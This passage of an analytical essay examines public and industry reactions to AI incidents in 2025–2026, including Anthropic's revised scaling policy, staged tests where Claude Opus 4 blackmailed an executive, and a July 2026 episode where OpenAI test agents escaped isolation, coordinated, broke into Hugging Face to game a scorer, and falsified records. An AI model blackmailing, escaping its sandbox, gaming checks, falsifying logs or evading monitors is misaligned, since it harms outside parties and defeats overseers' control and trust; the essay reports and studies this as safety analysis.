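The company's main public argument was that if one careful company stops and the rest carry on, less careful people will build the same systems anyway. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive says it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

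AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic had also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. This is the same problem as Yudkowsky's smoke, which people can argue about. Even if a threshold contains the word "unambiguously", the evidence can still be ambiguous when a model gets close to it.

Futurism's report called the pause Anthropic's core safety commitment and suggested the company might be following OpenAI, which began with high principles and then took billions from Microsoft. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset but said the promise had never been as firm as it seemed. The policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

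That defence is accurate, but a promise that lapses under competition gives little protection, because strong competition is when a company is most tempted to ignore a red line. The argument about competitors is still serious, and it applies to any company that promises to stop alone.

Neither essay predicts this kind of failure. Anthropic's leaders were not too embarrassed to say AI was dangerous, and nothing suggests they had come to find it boring. Kaplan also signed the 2026 letter, which asked for government help in building a mechanism that could slow the leading developers. A company willing to stop, but only if others did too, would want this.

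Dropping the promise did not rule out pausing, either. Fortune reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training later in 2026, after their own systems caused incidents. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, welcomed the pauses and asked the companies to pause "proactively" next time.

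## Did the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 seem scary?

We can read Alexander's essay as a prediction that people will lose interest in the next frightening thing an AI does once they learn how it happened. To test this, we should ask separately whether people felt alarmed, whether they changed their beliefs and whether they acted. Someone who had long expected an incident may feel nothing and still think it serious, and a company can tighten its security even if no one there is frightened.

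### Staged tests

In 2025 much of the argument was about staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional firms, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

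Christopher Summerfield and colleagues objected to research on AI "scheming" in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into them. They argued that studies of scheming often lacked proper controls and a clear theory of what scheming is, and used words that implied human motives.

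This was a good reason to stay calm, because a model in a story where blackmail is the obvious next move may just be continuing the story. But Anthropic found that Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. That makes it less likely that the model was performing for its testers, though a model continuing a story might also call the story real. Alexander's claim was about things AIs had really done, so calm about staged blackmail is weak evidence for or against it.

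### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a flag, as in o1's exercise. OpenAI left off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

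The agents got around both restrictions. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained some private data and administrator-level access to several of the company's computer clusters. Agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI too. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later.

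OpenAI (2026) first said the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that they did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task anyway, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

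The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Their explanation of the motive rests largely on the reasoning the attacking agents wrote out as they worked. Their account also stops at 13 July, so it omits most of what the attacking agents did inside OpenAI. The overall picture is still well supported, because OpenAI's own investigation reached much the same conclusions.

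### Reasons to stay calm

Several experts gave the sort of explanation Alexander would have expected. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* that the failure lay with people, who had relaxed the security controls, underestimated the model and built a test that measured its success by whether it reached an objective. Alan Woodward, another cybersecurity academic, told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

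In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but thinks they describe the danger, as in the thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the world into them. Woodward's version is less accurate than Buckley's, because the agents didn't follow ExploitGym's instruction to use the intended method.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought that a freely downloadable model from 2025 could do the same in most networks if someone gave it the right tools. He said people were surprised only because they assumed "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". He was partly right, since OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and the company admitted that early signs should have led to a faster response. But the agents also found flaws that nobody had known about. If a freely downloadable model could have done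 this, the danger is also more widespread than it looked. Weak sandboxes also don't explain how the agents cooperated, which METR described only after Ptacek wrote his comments on 22 July.

The economist Tyler Cowen seems to have taken comfort from how little harm the agents did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who mistakenly concludes that the cancer is mild because the first symptom is a mild cough.

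The comparison is a little unfair to Cowen. Doctors know how cancer develops from millions of other patients, but nobody has a comparable record of AIs escaping control, so we can learn something from one mild case. But the case was mild in large part because of what the agents were trying to do. They had free access to several clusters and used it to look for clues about a scorer. An intruder trying to destroy data with the same access could have done much more damage.

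Alexander quotes a narrower point from Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. Many people Shlegeris knew were saying the incident proved that current alignment training does not work. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any such training, in which case the incident did not prove this. He worried that people concerned about AI would claim too much and look foolish later.

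A later experiment bears on this. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company describes giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with tempting ways to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had also taken part in the July incident, went for the bait in 56% of tests without its production safeguards. Astra, a newer model with more alignment training, never did. So whatever training Sol had was not enough on its own, but better training may help. (A model that recognised the bait as a trap would also have passed.)

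Other people did not believe the story. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes social media users who called it a marketing stunt, and Haggstrom heard the same from an academic computer scientist. The marketing explanation is hard to believe, since OpenAI had to admit that its models had attacked another company for days before it noticed. Disbelief also differs from the boredom Alexander predicted.

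### Alarm and changes of mind

Early news coverage made the break-in sound frightening. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport quotes the Wall Street Journal, which called it "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and the Associated Press, which brought up the director of *The Terminator*. But headlines can't show how many readers were worried. Measuring that would take a poll that asked the same question shortly before and after the incident, and the evidence of alarm comes from individuals instead.

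OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander quotes this remark and was baffled by it, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like this. He also acknowledged that Altman might be pretending to be concerned.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had been warning about AI for years, but the Hugging Face attack still surprised her. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes what changed her view of it. The attack involved more agents than anyone had reported, some gave up their own runs to help the group, and some falsified records of the commands they had run. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure was her impression of how far the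 behaviour had moved, not a probability of takeover.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation and had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 15% without really believing it. The writer had also scoffed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a laboratory test. After the break-in, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds.

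Both of them worked on AI safety, so their reactions are weak evidence about the general public. But their reactions don't fit Alexander's theory well, because they knew how the incident had happened and the explanation made it *more* alarming, whereas the details had made the AI Scientist less alarming in 2024. The 2026 incident was first understood as a simple case of some models stealing an answer key. Investigators then found that hundreds of agents had organised to deceive a scorer.

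### What people did

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. Nearly 1,400 people signed it, according to Platformer, including Amodei and Pachocki. The organisers had probably started before the admission, and campaigners had wanted a slowdown for years, so the break-in may have helped the letter without causing it. After METR's report, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had signed the letter, called the attack a "wakeup call".

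OpenAI acted too. Altman said it had paused training, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the details. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

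It is less clear how much of this was a response to the break-in. OpenAI cited both the incident and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI had halted some research work immediately after the incident, before it announced its concerns about Astra, so at least part of the response must have been to the break-in.

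The slowdown was also short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile broken up that team. Senior staff in other teams took over the work, but no single team now sees all of it.

In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down quickly. Lieu named the incident as a reason. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that when reporters asked Altman whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings with lawmakers, he answered "not really".

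In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. That month President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The break-in had evidently not persuaded him by September, and he did not link his softer tone to it in these remarks.

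California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. This is close to Buckley's explanation, but the state uses it to accuse OpenAI. An ordinary cause can be a reason to act, because if people made the mistake, somebody can be held responsible for it.

### Did the model cross OpenAI's red line?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required extra safeguards during development once a model reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards.

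Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, asked outside experts whether the July models qualified. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it looked "awfully like" they did. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading, but said it was unclear whether the agents' exploits covered "all severity levels". The case is also ambiguous because the framework describes what a *model* can do, and about 700 agents had pooled their work. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question.

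On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and put GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. On 1 September it confirmed Astra's Critical rating and said Astra was the first model to receive one. OpenAI had therefore not given that rating to the research model that drove the break-in, even though that model had attacked another company and Astra had taken no part.

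The framework helped slow Astra down, which counts against the idea that red lines are useless. But it did not settle what to call the model that had done the frightening thing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels that were only hypothetical when it was written.

### What Alexander made of it

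Alexander listed the mitigating facts in his first post on the break-in, *The Hugging Face Incident* (Astral Codex Ten), so that nobody could accuse him of hiding them. The AI was taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had turned off some guardrails and might have botched the test environment. Hugging Face had used another AI to work out what had happened. And none of this was very surprising, given that AIs already cheated and could hack well.

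Alexander had excused o1 on almost the same grounds two years earlier. This time he said that people who played the incident down were missing the point. The AI had in some sense done what it was told, but "that's how misalignment was always going to work!"

His second post departs further from the 2024 essay, in which he had expected dangers to seem boring once they happened. He now thought that most people refuse to accept an obvious problem until it happens, then start taking it seriously, and he found some hope in that.

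The size of the incident may explain much of the difference. Hugging Face was a victim outside OpenAI, and law enforcement was investigating, so OpenAI could not treat the matter as a bug in its own test. But having an outside victim was probably not enough to make an incident famous. Anthropic admitted in late July that its models had broken into outside systems in three cases, and these drew less attention. METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and most of them never became famous.

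The investigation renewed interest in the story in late August and supplied the details that had shaken Cotra. AI had also improved a great deal, and "It was only trying to pass the test" is less reassuring about a model that can break into a company than about a weak hacker like o1. Some people were becoming more worried for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast for superintelligence much closer, and he gave AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. These causes are hard to separate, because weaker models could not have carried out an attack that needed a 91-page report.

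Alexander does not expect a superintelligence to give such warnings, because it would understand that they make people act and would try to avoid them. The July agents were far from doing this. They tampered with their own records to fool an automated scorer, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, the kind of evidence METR's investigators had relied on to work out what happened in July. The overview also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.
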